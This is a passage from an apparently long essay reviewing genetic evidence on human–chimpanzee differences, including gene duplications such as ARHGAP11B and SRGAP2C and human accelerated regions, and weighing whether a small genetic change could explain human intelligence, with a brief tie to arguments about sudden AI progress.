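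The 1.23 per cent figure covers only stretches where each letter has a counterpart in the other genome, so it excludes insertions and deletions. These add up to about 90 million letters. Including them raises the total difference to about 4 per cent, according to Varki and Altheide's *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*.

The complete ape genomes that Yoo and colleagues published in 2025 pushed the figure higher, because they contain long repetitive regions missing from the earlier drafts. Between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome did not line up one-to-one with the genome compared to it, though part of this reflects the difficulty of aligning repeats. For humans and chimpanzees the figure is 13.3 to 14.9 per cent, according to *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), an article on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb. The same method gives differences of 8.8 per cent among chimpanzees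 and up to 13.8 per cent among gorillas. Two gorillas can therefore differ about as much as a human and a chimpanzee, so the measure is a poor guide to what makes a species distinctive.

The percentages differ because one mutation can affect many letters. The Panda's Thumb gives the example of a 60-letter stretch in which one mutation has changed a letter and another has inserted nine more. Counting the two mutations gives a difference of 3.3 per cent, while counting the ten affected letters gives 16.7 per cent. Counting mutations makes more sense if we want to know how many steps evolution took.

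Some mutations rearranged much larger pieces of DNA. Yoo and colleagues traced all 26 large rearrangements that distinguish human chromosomes from those of other great apes, and catalogued 1,140 inversions, which are stretches of DNA that are reversed in one species relative to another. The human line has about a fifth as many inversions as expected for its age. Other rearrangements copied whole genes, including a few active in the developing brain, but by these counts the human genome has not changed unusually fast.

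### Why most of the differences do nothing

A neutral mutation, one with no effect on survival or reproduction, can spread to the whole population by chance. A population of N individuals has 2N copies of each DNA letter. If each copy mutates at a rate u per generation, then 2Nu new mutations appear at that letter each generation, and each neutral one has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually replacing all the others. Multiplying the two gives u, so neutral changes build up at the mutation rate, whatever the size of the population. With one copying error per 100 million letters, a genome of three billion letters gains about 30 neutral changes per generation. Over 240,000 generations, that adds up to about 7 million changes in the human line and another 7 million in the chimpanzee line.

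Most of the remaining 21 million single-letter differences probably come from variation that existed before the split. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the ancestral population had an effective size of 198,000, meaning that chance affected it about as much as it would affect an idealised population of that size. Two copies of the genome from such a population would differ at about 0.8 per cent of their letters (four times the effective size times the mutation rate), or 24 million. Adding the 14 million differences that arose later gives 38 million, close to the 35 million the consortium counted. Yoo and colleagues inferred the population size from DNA differences, so the agreement is not an independent check. But chance alone can easily account for the raw total.

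Early populations in the human line also already contained millions of variants, so selection could begin acting on these before every useful mutation had appeared.

In 2005, NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, noted that most of the differences lie in DNA of little or no known function, but that as many as 3 million might lie in genes or other functional regions. If half of those arose in the human line and only one in a hundred affected the brain, that would still be 15,000 changes. At two bits per letter, they would take up less than 4 kilobytes, an amount that all but the strictest limits on selection would allow.

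### Estimating the share that matters

Geneticists can detect selection by comparing differences between species with variation within a species. Some changes to a gene alter the protein it codes for, while others are silent. Suppose that common variants among living people include one protein-altering change for every three silent ones. If chance alone fixed the differences between humans and chimpanzees, the ratio should be about the same, so 99 silent differences should come with about 33 protein-altering ones. If geneticists find 50, they can attribute about a third of them, the extra 17, to selection for useful changes.

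The chimpanzee consortium found that the two ratios were close, and concluded that useful changes made up a smaller share of protein differences than some earlier reports had suggested. The typical protein has changed by only one amino acid (a unit of the protein chain) in each lineage, and 29 per cent of proteins are identical in the two species. Comparing the ratios gives only an estimate of the overall proportion of useful changes, so it would miss a single decisive mutation among thousands of neutral ones.

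Other researchers try to shorten the list of candidates. Mier, Andrade-Navarro and Morett (2025), in *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced*, started with 122,490 positions where human and chimpanzee proteins have different amino acids. They removed a position if any person in a large genetic database had the chimpanzee version, or if another primate had the human one. They also removed positions near the ends of proteins and in dense clusters, where the sequences were probably misaligned. This cut the list by 95 per cent, to 6,210 changes in 4,475 proteins. Only 1,301 of these changes were at positions where at least 10 of the 11 other primates had the same amino acid, which suggests that the position matters.

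These filters are probably too strict, because a position drops off the list if a useful change spread through the human line and a mutation later reversed it in one person. The list also covers only proteins, whereas many of the best candidates for important changes are in regulatory DNA.

Estimates for the brain differ. In 2004 Bruce Lahn's group at the University of Chicago studied 214 brain genes and found that they had evolved faster in the line leading to humans than in the line leading to macaque monkeys. HHMI, a medical research institute, reported Lahn's rough calculation that human brain evolution involved hundreds if not thousands of mutations. But the human and macaque lines separated 20 to 25 million years ago, so most of these changes could be older than the split from chimpanzees. Chung-I Wu, also at Chicago, later compared thousands of genes and found that those active in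 the brain had changed more slowly in humans than in the other species. According to Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace*, Wu thinks brain proteins interact with so many others that most changes to them do harm. Both results could be right, since a few hundred genes that guide brain growth might change quickly while the thousands that keep brain cells running barely change.

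### Could one mutation have produced language?

The best-developed theory that traces language mainly to one mutation is that language came from merge, an operation for combining words into larger units. In 2016, Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argued for such a theory on evolutionary grounds. They claimed that merge appeared within a period of roughly 100,000 years, which was too short for several mutations to arise and spread.

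De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested this argument by granting Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions. They separately estimated the probability that a mutation would occur and the probability that it would then reach fixation.

De Boer and colleagues assumed that the advantage s of a beneficial mutation has probability density 30e^(−30s). The exponential shape comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a big sample. If a species is already well adapted, few mutations will improve it, and large improvements will be much rarer than small ones. Experiments on a virus suggested a rate between 37 and 53 instead of 30, so the lower rate they chose makes large advantages more likely.

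For the second, their formula for one new mutation in a reasonably large population simplifies to 1 − e^(−2s/(2+s)). If carriers have twice as many children as everyone else, their advantage, s, is 1 and the mutation reaches fixation about 49 per cent of the time. If s is 0.01, the chance is about 1 per cent, half of what Haldane's rule gives, because the model allows more luck in who reproduces. Mutations with large advantages therefore have a good chance of reaching fixation, but they almost never occur. In the model, about three-quarters of beneficial mutations have an advantage above 0.01, but only one in 11 trillion has an advantage of 1 or more.

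De Boer and colleagues then simulated a population of 1,500, adding up successful mutations until their combined advantage passed 1. A single mutation was not a realistic way to reach that total. Nearly every run included at least one fairly large step, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. The average successful mutation in this model has an advantage of about 0.065, so a typical run would take about 16 mutations. The shortage of time doesn't make a single mutation more plausible, because several mutations can spread at once.

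The result depends heavily on how large the total advantage is. If merge raised the number of surviving children by only 10 per cent, a single step would be quite plausible, since nearly one in five successful mutations in the model gives at least that much advantage. It is also uncertain how well data from a virus apply to humans.

A more serious problem with using this result against the small-change argument is that the model measures a mutation's advantage by number of offspring. A mutation might raise that number by 2 per cent and still make possible the writing, mathematics and engineering that came much later. De Boer and colleagues have good reason to reject a single mutation with an enormous reproductive benefit, but that is different from rejecting one with an enormous effect on what humans could eventually do.

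### The rise and fall of the FOXP2 sweep

For years the gene FOXP2 looked like evidence for a genetic change of that kind. Researchers discovered its importance in 2001 by studying a family in which 15 people across three generations had trouble with the rapid mouth movements of speech, and with producing and understanding language. All of them had a mutation in one copy of FOXP2, which regulates other genes. In 2002, two groups reported that the human protein differs from the chimpanzee one by two amino acids, as Fisher (2019) recounts in *Human genetics*. Both groups also saw signs of a selective sweep, in which a useful variant spreads so quickly that it carries the DNA around it to high frequency. They dated the sweep to within the past 200,000 years.

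One of the two studies had looked for the sweep in just 20 people. It used Tajima's D, a statistic that compares the number of variable sites in a sample with the average difference between two of its members. After a sweep, nearly everyone has the same version of the surrounding DNA, apart from new mutations that few people share. These mutations add variable sites but barely raise the average difference between two people, which makes D negative.

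The dating failed first, in 2007, when researchers found both amino acid changes in Neanderthal DNA. The changes were therefore probably already fixed in the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans, at least 400,000 years ago. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues then repeated the search with hundreds of genomes in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (2018). When they pooled people in roughly the proportions of the original sample, with three-quarters from outside Africa, D again fell in the lowest 5 per cent of the genome, but when they analysed Africans and Eurasians separately, it was normal. Pooling can look like a sweep because variants that are common only in the smaller group look rare in the whole sample.

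The two amino acid changes may still have mattered. Mice with the human version show altered plasticity in some brain circuits, and tests for older selection on the gene were inconclusive. But Fisher points out that the mutations that cause speech disorders are separate from the changes that happened in human evolution. The family's difficulties show that speech needs a working copy of FOXP2, but they are not evidence that changing the gene gave speech to an ape.

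### Changes that Neanderthals lacked

Ancient DNA allows a narrower comparison between modern humans and Neanderthals, whose ancestors separated about 600,000 years ago. Any variant that everyone alive has and Neanderthals lacked probably spread after that. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* (2022) reports just under 100 such changes to amino acids and about 30,000 outside protein-coding DNA, including variants that almost everyone has. These changes cover roughly the last tenth of the time since the split from chimpanzees. They came after most of the growth in brain size, since Neanderthal brains were as large as ours.

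The list of protein changes keeps shrinking as geneticists sequence more people. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, checked 37 supposedly fixed positions in about 455,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They found people with the archaic version at 17 of the positions, leaving 20. Even those are unlikely to be strictly fixed, because with eight billion people and one copying error per 100 million letters, about 50 people alive today should have a new mutation back to the archaic letter at any given position.

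The biggest dispute is over TKTL1, a gene on the X chromosome whose protein differs by one amino acid between Neanderthals and nearly all modern humans. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version led to more basal radial glia, stem cells that produce many of the neurons in the upper layers of the cortex. They found this both in animals and in organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. *Sphingolipids and Ceramides in Brain Development* (2025) attributes the effect in mice to cells making more fatty acids, which they use to build their membranes. Pinson and colleagues suggested that the change helped to enlarge the frontal lobe in modern humans.

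Other researchers soon pointed out that some living people have the Neanderthal version. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) gives the proportion as between 0.03 and 0.2 per cent, which would be millions of people worldwide. Molz and colleagues found 62 such people in the UK Biobank. Five had brain scans, and the size and thickness of their frontal lobes were mostly in the middle of the normal range. Men have only one X chromosome, so a man with the Neanderthal version has no modern copy to compensate. Of nine such men with education records, four had degrees.

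Five scans cannot rule out a modest effect, and other genes might compensate as the brain grows. But if this one amino acid made a dramatic difference to the human brain, that difference should have been easier to see. Molz and colleagues' result is a good reason to distrust large effects found in organoids and mice until someone has looked for them in people.

NOVA1 is a better candidate in one respect, because the modern version is nearly universal. Tajima and colleagues found it in all but six of 650,058 human sequences. The gene's protein helps neurons splice RNA, which means cutting and rejoining the working copy of a gene before the cell uses it to make a protein. When the researchers gave mice the modern human version, 720 splicing events changed in the midbrain. The affected genes included four of the 22 linked to vocal behaviour, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Pups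 with the human version called about as often as ordinary pups but at different pitches, and adult males made more complex high-pitched calls while courting.

This evidence is far from establishing a link to language. Mothers showed no preference between recordings of the two kinds of pups. Putting back the archaic variant changed the growth of human organoids in some studies but not in another that used different stem cells. Molz and colleagues call the link to spoken language speculative, because nobody has tested the speech of living people who have the archaic variant.

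Even if the human variant of NOVA1 helped people speak, it probably spread slowly. Tajima and colleagues estimate its advantage at 0.08 per cent. In a population of about 10,000, a variant with that advantage would take about 22,000 generations, or more than 500,000 years, to reach fixation.

### Many variants of small effect

Geneticists can also look for the variants that influence brains and abilities in people today. In a genome-wide association study, they compare the DNA of many people at millions of positions and test whether people with a particular letter at one position score slightly higher on some trait. Such studies have linked hundreds of regions of the genome to brain size and to scores on cognitive tests. Both traits are polygenic, meaning that many variants influence them. Nearly all the common variants have tiny effects, so the studies need large samples, and no common variant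 comes close to separating high scorers from low ones.

Some of the associations are misleading, because families pass on homes and schooling along with DNA. Genome-wide studies also cannot detect the effect of a variant that everyone shares, because it cannot explain why people differ. If one mutation had transformed the human brain two million years ago and then spread to everyone, these studies would not detect it. The studies do show that brain size, like oil content in maize, has many small genetic influences for selection to act on.

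### Why the range among living people says little about design

Some people base their case for sudden AI progress on differences among humans rather than between humans and chimpanzees. They reason that because the brains of the least and most able people have almost the same design, the distance between them must be short, and an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range will quickly pass the top. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies that the most able people may just have fewer faults in the same design. By analogy, if a rocket car barely moves because its fuel tank is broken, a mechanic could fix it in an afternoon, but the same repair would not help an inventor whose first rocket car has just reached two miles per hour.

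Slightly harmful mutations could produce a wide range of ability in this way. Suppose that a mutation at any of 10 million letters would slightly impair the brain and reduce the number of surviving children by 1 per cent. With one copying error per 100 million letters, and two copies of each letter, a baby has on average 0.2 new mutations of this kind. Selection takes about 100 generations to remove each one, so the average person has about 20. By chance, most people would have between 11 and 29. The width of that range depends on the mutation rate, the number of vulnerable letters and the strength of selection, but not on how hard it was for evolution to arrive at the design.

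Nobody knows how much of the variation in ability comes from harmful mutations. Grace claims only that they could plausibly account for much of it, and that this possibility is enough to weaken the inference. In a comment on the essay, a reader suggests that computers might also quickly become better versions of an existing design. Grace replies that this would require developers to have a good design but only broken copies of it, which would be strange when so many people are trying to build the best system they can.

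The reply does not apply to chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee is not a human with broken parts. Grace agrees in the same discussion that the gap between the best chimpanzee and the best human seems to come from improvements in design. Grace adds that if selection for intelligence was weak in the human line, the gap should be small too, roughly in proportion to the selection pressure.

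## Gene duplications found only in humans

Geneticists have struggled to find single-letter changes with a clear effect on the human brain. They have had more success with human-specific duplications, which are extra copies of genes, or parts of genes, that no other living ape has. Researchers have put several of these copies into mice, ferrets and monkeys, and some of the animals developed a larger cortex or differently connected neurons. Duplications are probably the best candidates in the genome for a small change that could transform a brain.

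### How a copy arises

During recombination, an animal's matching chromosomes line up and exchange pieces. Where two nearby stretches of DNA resemble each other, the chromosomes sometimes line up wrongly, so that the first stretch on one chromosome sits opposite the second stretch on the other. After the exchange, one chromosome has two copies of everything between those stretches and the other has none. Geneticists call the copies segmental duplications if they are at least 1,000 letters long and at least 90 per cent identical. The new copy adds another place where the chromosomes can line up wrongly, so regions that have duplicated once often go on gaining and losing copies.

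A duplicated stretch of DNA can begin or end in the middle of a gene, so the copy often contains only part of that gene. Many of these fragments do nothing. But *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain* (Song, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original gene still does its job, so a species can tolerate changes in the copy that would be harmful in the original.

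A partial copy can also interfere with its parent gene. Many proteins work in pairs, and the protein fragment made from a partial copy may still pair with a complete protein. If the mixed pair doesn't work, each fragment disables one complete protein. This kind of interference is much easier to evolve than a new function, since the fragment only has to keep the part that pairs.

Duplication can add tens of thousands of letters to the genome in one generation, but nearly all the information in them was already there, so it does not get round the limits on how fast selection can work. Selection adds design information only by favouring animals that have the extra copy, and later by favouring useful changes to it.

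### Counting the copies

Song and colleagues estimate that humans have about 100 gene duplications. Roughly 10 of the copied genes are used by cells, present in every human genome examined so far, and free of common variants that cut their proteins short.

A newer search by Daniela Soto, Megan Dennis and colleagues, published in *Cell* in July 2025, produced a much longer list. UC Davis Genome Center's *Finding Human Brain Genes in Duplicated DNA* describes their method. Duplicated DNA is hard to sequence because short pieces from different copies look alike, and nobody can tell where each piece belongs. Soto's team used the first complete human genome, from 2022, to list duplicated genes. They kept those that are active in the brain, present in everyone in an international sample, and similar from one person to the next. About 250 gene families met these criteria.

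The team then tested some of these genes in zebrafish by deleting the fish's own versions and adding the human copies. GPR89B made the fish's brains slightly bigger. FRMPD2B altered signalling at synapses, the junctions between neurons. Rat neurons with extra FRMPD2, from the same gene family, formed more synapses, according to *Human-specific multicopy gene FRMPD2 promotes synapse formation via recruitment of neuroligin 1*. Zebrafish are cheap and develop quickly, but they have no layered cortex, so experiments on them can only suggest which genes to test next.

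The shorter list relies on older genome sequences that had gaps in these regions, and Song and colleagues expect complete genomes to improve the count. Over 6 million years, 10 duplications would average one every 600,000 years. If each of the 250 families represented one duplication, the average would be one every 24,000 years, or about every thousand generations. At either rate, one duplication could have mattered far more than the rest.

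Yoo and colleagues estimate that each ape lineage has hundreds of duplications of its own that may contain working genes, so having many doesn't set humans apart. If duplications made humans different, it must be because of which genes they copied.

One way to find important gene duplications is to look at which genes are active in fetal brains. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* identifies 15 human-specific genes especially active in the cells that build the cortex. Most came from whole or partial duplications, but FAM182B became longer when a single-letter DNA change removed an early stop signal.

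### SRGAP2C and slower synapses

All mammals have the gene SRGAP2A, whose protein helps synapses mature and limits how many of them a neuron has. According to *Complex intrachromosomal rearrangement in 1q leading to 1q32.2 microdeletion*, a duplication about 3.4 million years ago copied only the first 9 of the gene's 22 exons (the pieces that cells join together when making a protein), which produced SRGAP2B. A second duplication, about 2.4 million years ago, copied SRGAP2B to produce SRGAP2C, and a third produced SRGAP2D about 1 million years ago. Researchers have mostly studied SRGAP2C, which is more active in the human brain than SRGAP2B, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*.

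SRGAP2C interferes with its parent gene, SRGAP2A. The SRGAP2C protein is unstable because it lacks the last 49 amino acids of one section of the parent protein. It can still pair with the parent protein, which cells then break down. Neurons with SRGAP2C therefore behave as if they had less SRGAP2A, forming more synapses that mature more slowly.

In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function* (2021), Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues bred mice with SRGAP2C in the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. They traced the extra connections with a modified rabies virus that spreads from an infected neuron only to the neurons that send it signals directly. Neurons with SRGAP2C received more input from nearby and distant parts of the cortex, but no more from deeper regions of the brain. When the researchers vibrated a rod against the whiskers of awake mice, 34 per cent of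 the recorded neurons became more active in mice with SRGAP2C, compared with 23 per cent in ordinary mice.

The same group trained mice to tell two rough surfaces apart with their whiskers, in one session a day for 50 days. Of the 20 ordinary mice, 60 per cent learned to choose correctly at least three-quarters of the time, compared with about 90 per cent of the 18 mice with SRGAP2C. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), although it appeared in two separately tested groups. SRGAP2C therefore made mice more likely to learn a task that most ordinary mice can already learn.

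Monkeys are a closer match to humans, but experiments on them use far fewer animals. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, followed four macaques with SRGAP2C and four without it. At three months, the engineered monkeys had smaller brains, partly because the animals were smaller. At three years, their brains were still growing, while the ordinary monkeys' brains had already peaked in size. At two years, the part of the cortex that processes touch in other engineered monkeys had more thin, immature dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where most excitatory synapses form.

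Meng and colleagues also timed the monkeys as they picked food out of holes of different widths. The engineered monkeys were slower than the others at three to four years old, but faster and more successful at seven to eight. This fits the idea that slower development is a disadvantage early in life and a benefit later. But four animals are too few to rule out ordinary differences between individuals. Each also had four to six copies of SRGAP2C, inserted at random places in the genome and controlled by a switch from another gene.

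Stronger evidence about timing comes from an experiment described in *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (Libé-Philippot, 2025). Researchers reduced the activity of SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C in human neurons and transplanted the neurons into mouse brains. Human neurons normally take 5 to 10 years to form their synapses, compared with months in macaques and weeks in mice, and they largely keep this pace when transplanted into a mouse. After 18 months, the altered neurons had as many synapses as those of a child aged 5 to 10.

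So human neurons depend on these genes for their slow development. But adding SRGAP2C to mice does not make their neurons develop as slowly as human ones. In Schmidt and colleagues' mice, the spines had reached normal size by adulthood, at about nine weeks. Libé-Philippot lists other influences that slow human neurons, including changes in gene regulation and metabolism, and suggests that having several makes the slow pace more reliable.

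### NOTCH2NL and longer cell division

The neurons of the cortex come from progenitor cells, which begin as a layer lining the fluid-filled cavities of the fetal brain. Early on, a progenitor mostly divides into two more progenitors. Later it starts producing neurons, or cells that will soon produce them. If every progenitor doubled one more time before this switch, the brain would have twice as many neurons. Tripling the number would take about 1.6 extra rounds, since 2 to the power of 1.6 is roughly 3. Real brains don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it explains how a small delay in the switch could add many neurons.

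A signalling system called Notch helps control when the switch happens. Notch receptors on a progenitor's surface respond to a protein called Delta on neighbouring cells, which keeps the progenitor dividing. Delta on the progenitor's own surface weakens this response by binding to those receptors. NOTCH2NL is a fragment of a receptor gene, NOTCH2, and its protein keeps the cell's own Delta away from the receptors. This strengthens the Notch signal, so the cell keeps dividing.

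The duplicated fragment of NOTCH2 covers about 70,000 DNA letters, according to *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*. It includes the gene's first four exons and a fifth that formed from DNA that does not code for protein in NOTCH2. Other apes have similar fragments but do not seem to make the NOTCH2NL protein. In the human line, DNA from NOTCH2 later replaced part of a broken fragment and repaired it. Geneticists usually date this repair to 3 or 4 million years ago. More duplications followed, and people now have three working versions, called A, B and C.

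*Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* reports that human brain organoids without NOTCH2NL are smaller than normal and that their progenitors turn into neurons too early. The results in mice are less consistent. Version A of the gene increased the number of basal progenitors, which have moved away from the cavity and are abundant in species with a large cortex. Version B increased only the apical progenitors, which stay in contact with the cavity. More apical progenitors will not enlarge the cortex unless more of them go on to produce basal progenitors.

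Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025), in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, tested whether a neighbouring human-specific gene, NBPF14, supplies the missing step. They injected the RNA of one or both genes into single progenitors in embryonic mouse cortex, and put the genes into chimpanzee organoids. Two days after the injection, an ordinary mouse progenitor had become 2.2 cells on average. NOTCH2NLB raised that number. NBPF14 did not, but it made more of the new cells leave the edge of the cavity. After one day, 43 per cent still touched the edge, compared with 66 per cent without the gene.

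With both genes, the tissue gained basal progenitors without depleting its apical ones. Eşiyok and colleagues conclude that NOTCH2NLB alone was unlikely to have enlarged the human cortex. Their experiments lasted one to eight days, so they measured early growth, not final brain size or animal behaviour.

NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB are next to each other on chromosome 1 and may have evolved as a unit. If one duplication copied both, a single event could have supplied two genes that are most useful together. Two genes that depend on each other would normally have to spread one after the other, which takes time.

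Deletions and duplications of this region of chromosome 1 give some support to its role in brain size. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports unusually small heads in 72 per cent of people with a deletion and unusually large heads in 42 per cent of those with a duplication. The region contains several other genes, so nobody can attribute these differences to NOTCH2NL alone. *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* reports that the number of copies of version C also varies among healthy people, though the numbers for versions A and B are very stable.

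### ARHGAP11B and a single letter

ARHGAP11B is the best genetic case for the small-change argument. According to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*, it began about 5 million years ago as a partial copy of the gene ARHGAP11A. Later, one letter in the copy changed from C to G.

The new letter changed how cells splice the gene's RNA. It created an additional place to cut, which removes 55 more letters. Cells read RNA three letters at a time, and 55 is not a multiple of three, so they read everything after the cut differently. As a result, the protein ends in 47 amino acids that the parent protein lacks. *Genes and Mechanisms Involved in the Generation and Amplification* explains that the gene's effect on progenitors depends on this new ending.

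The mutation did not require extraordinary luck. With one copying error per 100 million letters and a breeding population of 10,000, that exact change should occur about once every 15,000 generations, or about 13 times in 5 million years. However, most new mutations die out by chance, even useful ones.

Researchers first added ARHGAP11B to the brains of mouse fetuses. This increased the number of basal progenitors and caused folds in some of the brains, which are normally smooth. Ferrets have folded brains and far more basal radial glia than mice. These cells are the type of basal progenitor thought to matter most for a large cortex. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) report that adding the gene to ferrets markedly increased the number of these cells, prolonged neuron production and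 increased the number of neurons in the upper layers of the cortex.

Those experiments may have used unnaturally large amounts of the protein. A later experiment on marmosets, small monkeys with nearly smooth brains, used the gene's own switch to keep the amount close to normal. The fetuses still developed a larger, more folded cortex with more upper-layer neurons, according to *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*. The researchers studied only fetuses, so nobody knows how an adult marmoset with the gene would behave. Mice bred with normal amounts of the protein kept their larger cortex into adulthood and did better on cognitive tests.

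Adding ARHGAP11B to chimpanzee organoids doubled their basal progenitors, and blocking it in human organoids reduced basal progenitors to the chimpanzee level. One research group in Dresden and its former members did most of the work on this gene, so experiments by independent laboratories would be valuable.

### One large step or several

These experiments, especially the ones on marmosets, strongly suggest that a single genetic event can have a large effect on a brain. An extra gene whose effect depends on one changed letter of DNA can alter the cortex enough that the difference is visible to the naked eye.

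The dates fit a sudden jump less well. Three million years ago, Australopithecus and other early relatives of humans had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. If ARHGAP11B acquired its crucial letter soon after the duplication, the human line had the gene for about 2 million years without evolving a large brain. Nobody has dated the letter change closely, but Neanderthals also had it, so it is at least about 600,000 years old. SRGAP2C and the repaired NOTCH2NL appeared closer to the main increase in brain size, but the two may have appeared more than a million years apart. A sequence of useful duplications spread over several million years looks more like gradual improvement than one decisive mutation.

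No engineered animal has come close to human thinking. Engineered mice have improved at texture discrimination and other cognitive tests, and a few engineered monkeys have improved at food retrieval. This is weaker evidence against the small-change argument than it may seem, because a gene's effect can depend on the rest of the genome. As Song and colleagues point out, mice lack some features of the human brain, so a gene that does little in mice could have a large effect in an ape. Chimpanzee organoids are genetically much closer to the ancestors of humans, but they have no behaviour to test. The most direct experiment would be to raise a chimpanzee with these genes, which would be very hard to justify ethically.

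The number of copies of some supposedly important genes varies widely, which is another reason for caution. TBC1D3 makes the cortex grow and fold when researchers make it highly active in mice. Yet *Independent expansion, selection, and hypervariability of the TBC1D3 gene family in humans* finds that people can differ by as many as 20 copies, and that the gene duplicated independently in at least five primate lineages, only one of which led to humans. If every copy enlarged the brain, such variation should have obvious effects.

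A likely explanation is that most of the copies do little. *NPEPPS segmental duplication drives position effect expression of TBC1D3* attributes 45 to 96 per cent of the TBC1D3 family's activity to one copy at the end of a cluster. That copy is unusually active because another duplication, about 8.9 million years ago, placed a strong switch beside it. So the number of copies can be a poor measure of what a gene family does, and an important duplication can predate the split from chimpanzees.

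The three best-studied genes mostly change the amount or timing of processes that other mammals already have. ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL produce more of the usual progenitors, while SRGAP2C gives neurons more connections and more time to form them. None is known to build a new kind of circuit. This fits the bigger-brain version of the small-change argument better than the new-algorithm version, although different wiring could still change how a brain processes information.

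A duplicated gene can also become important without any new copy or change to its protein. Chimpanzees also have LRRC37B, a gene that makes human neurons less excitable, but Libé-Philippot reports that it is more active in human neurons. In chimpanzee neurons, its protein does not appear where electrical signals begin.

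## Changes in when and where genes are switched on

By the 1970s biologists could compare the proteins of different species, and they found that those of humans and chimpanzees were almost identical. In *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees* (1975), the geneticists Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson argued that the proteins differ too little to explain how differently the two species look and behave. They suggested that evolution had mainly changed how cells regulate their genes. According to a Macmillan biology textbook, they reasoned that a small change in the DNA that switches a gene on or off might have major consequences for the animal. This is close to the genetic half of the small-change argument, which nobody applied to AI until decades later.

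Later evidence mostly supports King and Wilson. Song and colleagues note that studies of several vertebrates attribute more than 80 per cent of useful DNA changes to regulatory DNA. This is probably because many genes work in several parts of the body. A mutation that alters a protein affects every tissue that uses it, so a change that helps the brain may harm the gut. A mutation in a switch that works only in the fetal brain has no such side effects.

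The best-studied switches are enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short sequences within the enhancer, and the DNA loops to bring the enhancer close to the start of the gene. Changing one letter in one of these sequences can make a transcription factor attach more tightly or not at all.

### Finding human accelerated regions

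A human accelerated region is a stretch of DNA that barely changed in other mammals or vertebrates but changed unusually fast in the human line. To find these regions, geneticists line up the genomes of many other animals and look for stretches that are nearly identical. Mutations occur there as they do elsewhere, so selection must have removed most of them, which suggests that the DNA does something important. Geneticists then estimate how many changes the human line would have gained at the usual slow rate and compare that with the actual number.

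The best-known example, HAR1, is 118 letters long. According to *Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA*, the chimpanzee version differs from the chicken version at two letters. The human line should have gained about 0.27 changes since the split from chimpanzees, but it gained 18. If changes occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of gaining exactly 18 is e^(−0.27) × 0.27¹⁸ / 18!, or about 7 in 10²⁷.

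Most accelerated regions are much less extreme. *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease* reports an average length of 266 letters, with about 1.7 human changes per 100 letters compared with 0.2 in chimpanzees. An average region therefore has four or five human changes, compared with about 0.5 at the chimpanzee rate. By the same formula, five or more changes should occur by chance in one region out of 4,400. A search through 100,000 conserved stretches would find about 23 such regions by chance, so geneticists need a stricter threshold than they would for a single stretch.

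The number of regions depends on which animals geneticists compare and how they define "conserved". Song and colleagues report 3,171 regions in total from the early searches, 312 from a newer comparison with 240 other mammals, and 1,674 from one that used many new primate genomes.

Even the longest list of accelerated regions covers very little DNA. At the average length and rate of change, its 3,171 regions contain about 14,000 human changes, or one in every 2,500 of the single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees. That is far too few to be "a big portion" of the 1 per cent difference between the genomes, as Gadye claims in *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*.

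These searches also miss any switch that evolved from DNA with no earlier function. A different search, for the fastest-changing DNA anywhere in the genome, found 1,596 regions, some of which act as enhancers in the developing cortex. *Adaptive sequence divergence forged new neurodevelopmental enhancers in humans* attributes their rapid change to a burst of selection before the human and Neanderthal lines split, helped by high mutation rates in those regions. This burst gives little support to the small-change argument because it involved many places in the genome.

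### How many are active in the developing brain

About 99 per cent of accelerated regions are outside protein-coding DNA, according to the Allen Institute, and many are enhancers. Researchers can test thousands of possible enhancers at once with a massively parallel reporter assay. They attach each sequence to a test gene with its own DNA barcode and put them all into cells. They then count how often each barcode appears in the cells' RNA, because a strong enhancer produces many copies of its barcode.

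*Enhancer Function and Evolutionary Roles of Human Accelerated Regions* (Whalen and Pollard, 2022) compared three such studies in neural cells. One found activity in 49 per cent of 3,132 regions, another in 41 per cent of 714, and the third in 12 per cent of 1,363. Of the 441 regions tested in all three studies, 113 were active in at least two and 18 in all three. The common claim that half of accelerated regions are active in the developing brain is therefore a high estimate, and about a quarter is a safer minimum.

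A region can also be active without having changed. Of the 441 regions, 37 had human and chimpanzee versions that differed in strength in at least two studies, and only four had versions that differed in all three.

### Swapping HARE5 between species

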